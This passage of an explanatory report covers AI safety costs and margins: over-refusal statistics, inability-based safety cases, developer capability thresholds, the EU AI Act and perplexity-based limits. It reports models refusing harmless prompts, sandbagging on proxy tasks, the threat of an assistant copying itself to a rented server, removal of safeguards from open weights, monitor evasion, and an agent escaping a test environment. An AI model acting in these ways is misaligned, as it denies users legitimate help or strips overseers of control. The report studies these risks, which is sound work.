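Adding harmless examples to the training more than halved the model's refusals of harmless prompts that look dangerous, but lowered safety by 3 points. The result beats STAR-1, an older method, on both measures. The model still refuses nearly five times as many of these prompts as it did originally. The safety tax formula omits this increase because it covers only reasoning. Ordinary users would see refusals less often, since most of their prompts don't look dangerous.

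Refusing more doesn't necessarily make a model safer. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between the share of harmless prompts a model refused and the share of toxic prompts that got an unsafe answer (r = −0.03). On one benchmark, Airavata-7B refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still answered 11.7% of the toxic ones unsafely. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts but gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, refusing 0.8% of harmless prompts and answering 0.2% of toxic ones unsafely.

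The correlation shows that many models are far from the best achievable trade-off and could improve on both measures at once. It doesn't show that a model can become more cautious without losing performance. Training quality differs between developers, so comparing their models can hide a trade-off within each one. Sun and colleagues' two versions do show a trade-off, because the version that refused fewer harmless prompts was also slightly less safe.

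Developers seem to have fixed much of the obvious over-refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026) reports that the classic tests for it are close to saturated for six current models. The paper then studies more debatable refusals, where the model is asked to name, as an opinion, a real institution that deserves some negative verdict. Claude Opus 5 refused each of the 60 chosen requests at least once in four tries, and some people would say it was right to refuse.

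### How the cost may change with capability

So far, "safety tax" has meant lost performance. It can also mean the spending that safety requires, as a percentage of spending on capability. This percentage may depend on how capable the technology is, and a safety tax function gives it for each level of capability.

Some problems have a solution that needs little further work once found, as noisy signals do with error-correcting codes. If such a solution costs £50 million, the safety tax is 50% of capability spending for a developer that spends £100 million on capability, and 5% for one that spends £1 billion. Other problems grow with the technology, as computer security does, and the tax may then stay at 10% however much the developer spends. The required percentage can also peak at some point in a technology's development. This peak matters more than the average if developers have to get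 through it safely while competing with each other.

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the safety tax to peak when AI systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Automated research could change conditions before still stronger systems arrive, so Cotton-Barratt sees a case for speeding up beneficial uses of AI first. The forecast concerns systems well beyond those in the experiments above. Sun and colleagues found no clear trend with size. Average general performance changed by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. However, these results measure lost performance, not the spending needed to prevent a disaster.

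The cost can also differ between tasks. Gooen (2026), in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, responds to the objection that a developer who pays a large tax will lose customers to one who doesn't. Gooen proposes using expensive, very safe agents only for the fewer than 1% of tasks that carry a catastrophic risk. If such an agent costs 20 times as much to run and handles 1% of equally costly tasks, the total bill rises by

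0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 − 1 = 19%

Using the expensive agent for every task would raise the bill by 1,900%. Reserving it for dangerous tasks would be cheaper, but those tasks are hard to identify in advance. If a cautious screen sends 5% of tasks to the expensive agent, the bill still rises by 95%, and an attacker could get past the screen by splitting one dangerous task into several that look harmless. The proposal works better for payments or changes to a power grid, where the risky step is easy to recognise, than for conversations about biology.

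### Which kinds of safety conflict with performance

One argument that safety can reduce performance is that if an agent has already found the best way to do its task, taking away some of its options can't improve the result and may make it worse. Wainwright and Eckersley speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance, and Turner and colleagues replied that this may be true of optimal agents but need not be of trained ones. Trained agents are rarely optimal, and a penalty for side effects may even help them learn, which is how Turner and colleagues explain the cases where their agent earned more reward than PPO. If they are right, such improvements may become rarer as agents get closer to the best possible performance.

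Restrictions on what an agent may do, like the limits on autonomy and generality discussed earlier, usually reduce how many tasks it completes. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) tested five sets of rules for agents that use tools. Under the three loosest sets, which prevented no violations, the agents completed 35.6% of their tasks. A stricter set prevented 59.7% of violations, but task completion fell to 13.3%. The strictest set prevented 68.1% of violations but halved task completion to 6.7%.

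Safety and performance improve together when the accident would also ruin the task. In *Risk-Constrained Belief-Space Optimization for Safe Control under Latent Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated robot tried to put objects into a receptacle. With a stricter safety setting, collisions with the outside of the receptacle fell from 27% of trials to none, and successful placements rose from 55% to 82%. The gain is only three placements in 11 trials, but it makes sense because a robot that hits the edge doesn't get the object in. Similarly, the racing car crashed in 45 of 60 laps with normal grip when it had no filter. The filter quadrupled the number of laps it finished, although the few it finished without the filter were faster.

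The reliability argument therefore applies to accidents such as double payments, and partly to prompt injection, because a hijacked assistant often fails at its own work too. Customers notice these failures and will pay to avoid them, but that doesn't make reliability automatic. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a report by the research organisation FAR.AI, predicts that capability will keep advancing on its own and calls reliability the neglected frontier.

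Safety and performance conflict more when the risk is misuse, because the safe response is to withhold something the user wants, and a model can't always distinguish a toxicologist from a poisoner. Human oversight also takes time, no matter how good the assistant becomes.

Wainwright and Eckersley found that their agents caused side effects partly by mistake and partly because the quickest route to the exit went through the green cells. Better training should reduce the mistakes, but it will not remove the shortcuts, and may make an agent better at finding them, unless the designer gives the agent a reason to go around the cells.

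## Margins between measured capability and danger thresholds

Because safeguards reduce performance, a developer would rather show that a system doesn't need them. The simplest way is to argue that the system can't do the dangerous thing. If an assistant can't design a virus, it won't do so by accident, for a criminal, or in pursuit of a goal of its own. But the developer can test only some of what a system can do, using the methods available at the time. The argument therefore needs a safety margin, a gap between the system's measured capability, including the uncertainty in that measurement, and the level at which it would be dangerous.

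### The argument from inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe the steps of a safety case based on inability:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the attacker, lists ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
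2. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests that the system could pass if it were able to carry out those plans.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it to do them, for example on human demonstrations.
4. The developer shows that this kind of training reliably brings out the ability to do the tasks.
5. The system will still be unable to do the tasks if it learns or someone modifies it while it is in use.
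6. The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful plans as the system and its users are.

If the feared harm is that the office assistant copies itself to a rented server, the proxy tasks might be to open an account with a hosting company, pay for it and transfer a very large file. Training on demonstrations matters because an assistant that hasn't been trained on these tasks might fail only for lack of practice, or on purpose. If it still fails after training on many demonstrations, it probably lacks the ability.

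The last two steps are harder to defend. Users can add scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory or a method for dividing up a task, and a red team is unlikely to find the best scaffolding for every task. Clymer and colleagues suggest either arguing that improvements in scaffolding will be too small to matter, or monitoring those improvements and reassessing the system. A forum post about *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a model from 2024, makes the similar point that outside evaluators with only shallow access to a model may fail to bring out an ability that users later find with more time and better techniques.

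Chance can also hide an ability. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a proxy task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

### The gap that safeguards hide

A refusal can look like inability, so evaluators need to test a version of the model without safeguards. Anyone who steals the model, or downloads it if the weights are open, can train the refusals away.

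In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, then tested the models' knowledge of dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. The gap between the safeguarded and unsafeguarded versions was wider for larger models.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen even if the safeguards worked equally well at every size:

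Safeguard gap = share of dangerous tasks the model can do × share it refuses

Suppose a small model can do 20% of the dangerous tasks in a test, a large one can do 80%, and safeguards make both refuse 90% of requests. With safeguards, the small model completes 2% of the tasks and the large one 8%, so the safeguards lower their scores by 18 and 72 percentage points. A tester who saw only the safeguarded versions might conclude that both were far below a danger threshold of 50%.

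For an open-weight model, the margin should start from the capability measured without safeguards. A developer that keeps its weights private can count safeguards toward the margin, but only as far as its protection against theft and jailbreaks justifies.

### A margin measured in time

A margin in capability lasts only until a newer model uses it up. METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI systems can handle, in skilled human time, was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a developer's best model can do ten-hour tasks and the developer thinks danger begins at 40 hours, the margin is a factor of four:

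Time left = doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ measured level) = 3.6 × log₂ 4 = 7.2 months

The developer has to test and respond within that time. If it tests every three months and needs two more to build safeguards, it needs five months of warning, or a margin of 2^(5/3.6) ≈ 2.6 times. If its tests might also underestimate the model's task length by half, the required margin rises to 5.2 times, so a fourfold margin is too small.

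The doubling time may also change. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. If task lengths began doubling twice as fast, the fourfold margin would last 3.6 months.

Progress can also come in jumps. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that the model advanced by more than eight months of ordinary progress in two months. A jump of that size could use up the 7.2 months in one release. Testing partway through training would help, since the developer could stop before finishing a model beyond the danger level.

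### Thresholds in developers' own frameworks

Several developers have published frontier safety policies, as Pistillo (2025) calls them in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*. In these policies, a company names capability levels it considers too dangerous without further protection, and commits to adding safeguards or stopping when a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to write such policies.

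Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase, so a model's effective compute could grow fourfold after it passed one test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger threshold at the next. But Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so better software alone could use up the buffer in a year.

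According to Anthropic, the current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. One of its thresholds covers AI that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". These statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going. Acting on an expected capability creates a margin of time before the capability arrives, although outsiders can't easily tell how long it is.

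OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for each kind of danger. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. For AI research, one sign of the Critical level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. If AI speeds up research gradually, the pace should double well before it increases fivefold, so Anthropic's threshold of a doubling would probably be reached before OpenAI's Critical level. However, the companies use different baselines, and OpenAI's High level would come earlier.

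Google DeepMind builds the margin into its tests by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, so that a model should trigger the alert before a later one reaches the level itself. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the alert for one level of hacking capability. Two thresholds are better than one because they establish in advance which result calls for preparation and which calls for full safeguards.

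Pistillo collects several criticisms of these policies, including that companies define the thresholds loosely. For example, OpenAI's original framework referred to "meaningfully improved" assistance with weapons, and two reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether a model provided it. The thresholds also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons for a change, but if it can move a threshold as its models approach it, the remaining margin is weak evidence of safety.

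Clymer and colleagues expected that developers would have to move from inability arguments to other kinds as systems became stronger. A control argument is that a system can't cause the harm given the restrictions around it, and a trustworthiness argument is that it could but won't. This shift has begun. OpenAI can no longer use inability to argue that Astra is safe in cybersecurity, because Astra crossed the Critical threshold in that area. In its August report, Anthropic still argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it also relies on evidence about their alignment and on safeguards. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly with scale.

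### Generality and compute in the EU AI Act

Regulators need legal thresholds they can check without months of testing. The European Union's AI Act uses both generality and training compute. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition treats generality as breadth, and the Act has no test for consistency.

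Breadth is hard to measure, so the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough rule. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with more compute than that but only able to transcribe speech would not count, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that it classifies as posing systemic risk. These models have "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the Commission but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, using criteria such as benchmark results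 and the number of users.

Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026.

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, which gives more warning than any test of a finished model, but compute is becoming a poorer guide to capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan also said that outside estimates had typically been too high.

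This doesn't show that those models escape the European rules, since a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is five times over the line. It matters more for rules with a higher threshold, such as California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which uses 10^26. And if compute requirements keep falling sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations now will take 10^25 in about 15 months:

log 10 ÷ log 6 ≈ 1.29 years

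A regulator could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but then the rules would cover more and more small developers, most of whose models would be harmless.

backslashN (2026) notes in a forum comment, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's figure includes the compute for reinforcement learning, and worries about proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less compute than expected, a group outside the monitored clusters could build one sooner. A reply points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10^26.

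Thresholds for training compute also don't count the computation a model does when people use it. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws in several jurisdictions are based on the assumption that capability comes from larger runs of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Companies have since made much of their progress by having models reason for longer before they answer, which adds computation after training.

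The generality condition can also exclude dangerous models. A biological design model may be too narrow to count as general-purpose and may need little compute, no matter how dangerous it is in skilled hands. Breadth is a reasonable way to find models with many possible uses, but regulators need a separate rule for narrow models in dangerous fields.

### Limits set by perplexity

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measure in November. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and suggests that developers set shared limits using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model gives a probability to each possible next token, a short piece of text. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

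Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss. It does not run out of hard questions, and Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

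Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, but doesn't know which ones. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning. This is a sensible use of a margin because developers can't write tests for capabilities they haven't foreseen.

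OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, followed on November 30. It called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the statement doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

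Any such limit would have to allow for the recent acceleration in pretraining progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A margin of 0.02, the width of Pachocki's window, would have lasted about 11 months at the old rate but lasts less than seven weeks at the new one.

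Kaplan welcomed the proposal but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
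| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of capability, but a higher loss doesn't rule it out. An inability argument depends on ruling out a capability, so perplexity can't support one by itself.

Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make a model's measured perplexity worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any token containing Z, so one such token in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick but might miss a subtler one.

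A third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

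Comparing companies is also difficult because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. If a word contributes 1.4 to the total, a model that splits it into two tokens averages 0.7 per token and one that splits it into four averages 0.35, even though both predicted the word equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily provide a shared set of test texts.

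*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. This supports the proposal to limit perplexity, because perplexity then tracks an ability that directly affects whether people can monitor a model. Such a limit could be useful even if it missed other advances.

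Larsen and colleagues judge the proposal good but incomplete, and that seems right. Kaplan would add a measure of finished models' overall capability, tests of whether they can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. A developer could treat each measure as a separate limit and stop when a model reached any of them. Under that rule, an unremarkable loss would not have been enough for o3 to pass. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the objection about reinforcement learning rests largely on OpenAI's own data.

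### Tracking precursor capabilities

Pistillo proposes replacing loosely defined thresholds with precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. To copy itself to a rented server, for example, an assistant might need to find its own files, get access to the server, pay for it and restart itself there. Pistillo calls such skills "penultimate redlines" and wants standards bodies to agree on a list for each major danger.

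Testing each step of a plan separately can give warning that a test of the whole plan would miss. If a plan has five independent steps and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time, it completes the plan in 0.6^5 ≈ 8% of attempts. At 90% per step, it completes the plan in 59%. An evaluator who tested only the whole plan might see a low score and then a sudden jump, although tests of the steps would have shown the model getting close.

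Testing for precursors can also show that a model is unable to carry out a dangerous plan. If the model lacks a skill that the plan requires, the evaluator doesn't need to run a dangerous test to find out. But a skill that seems necessary may not be. A model that can't pay for a server might persuade a person to pay, or use one that someone else left open. The evaluator therefore has to test for the alternatives too, and the red team may not think of them all. Precursors also give little warning if one new model acquires several at once.

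### What a wider margin costs

With a wider margin, a developer is less likely to miss a dangerous model but more likely to stop a harmless one. The size of both effects depends on how accurate the tests are. In the following example, a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks, and the error in measured task length is normally distributed on a log scale, with a standard deviation of one doubling. A measurement is then within a factor of two of the true value about two-thirds of the time.

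| Developer acts when the measured length reaches | Chance of missing a model that is really at 40 hours | Chance of stopping a model that is really at 10 hours | Warning before danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 50% | 2% | None |
| 20 hours | 16% | 16% | 3.6 months |
| 10 hours | 2% | 50% | 7.2 months |

Moving the trigger from 40 hours to 10 nearly eliminates missed dangerous models, but it stops half of the models that have only a quarter of the dangerous capability. More accurate tests reduce both kinds of error. If the standard deviation were half a doubling, a trigger at 20 hours would miss only 2% of the dangerous models and stop only 2% of the ten-hour ones. Spending on better measurement could therefore help a developer avoid a very wide margin.

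False alarms also wear down the people who have to respond to them. If most alerts lead to months of extra work on a harmless model, managers will be tempted to raise the threshold or treat the next alert as another mistake.

Delay puts a company at a disadvantage if its competitors don't wait. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment. Faisal reports that in late November Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself. Shared limits would reduce the disadvantage, which is one of OpenAI's arguments for them.

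Risk can also build up during a delay. Larsen and colleagues warn that if companies stop training stronger models but keep improving their algorithms, they will accumulate unused advances. Someone could steal those advances, or a company that left the agreement could apply them all at once. Larsen and colleagues still expect the extra time to be worthwhile, and would prefer to limit algorithmic research too.

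Users also lose the benefits of whatever the developer withholds. A model that can help design a virus may also help design a vaccine, and a margin wide enough to rule out help with viruses will often rule out help with vaccines. Giving verified researchers the unrestricted version, as Anthropic does with Mythos, recovers some of those benefits but makes the margin depend on how well the company checks who the researchers are.
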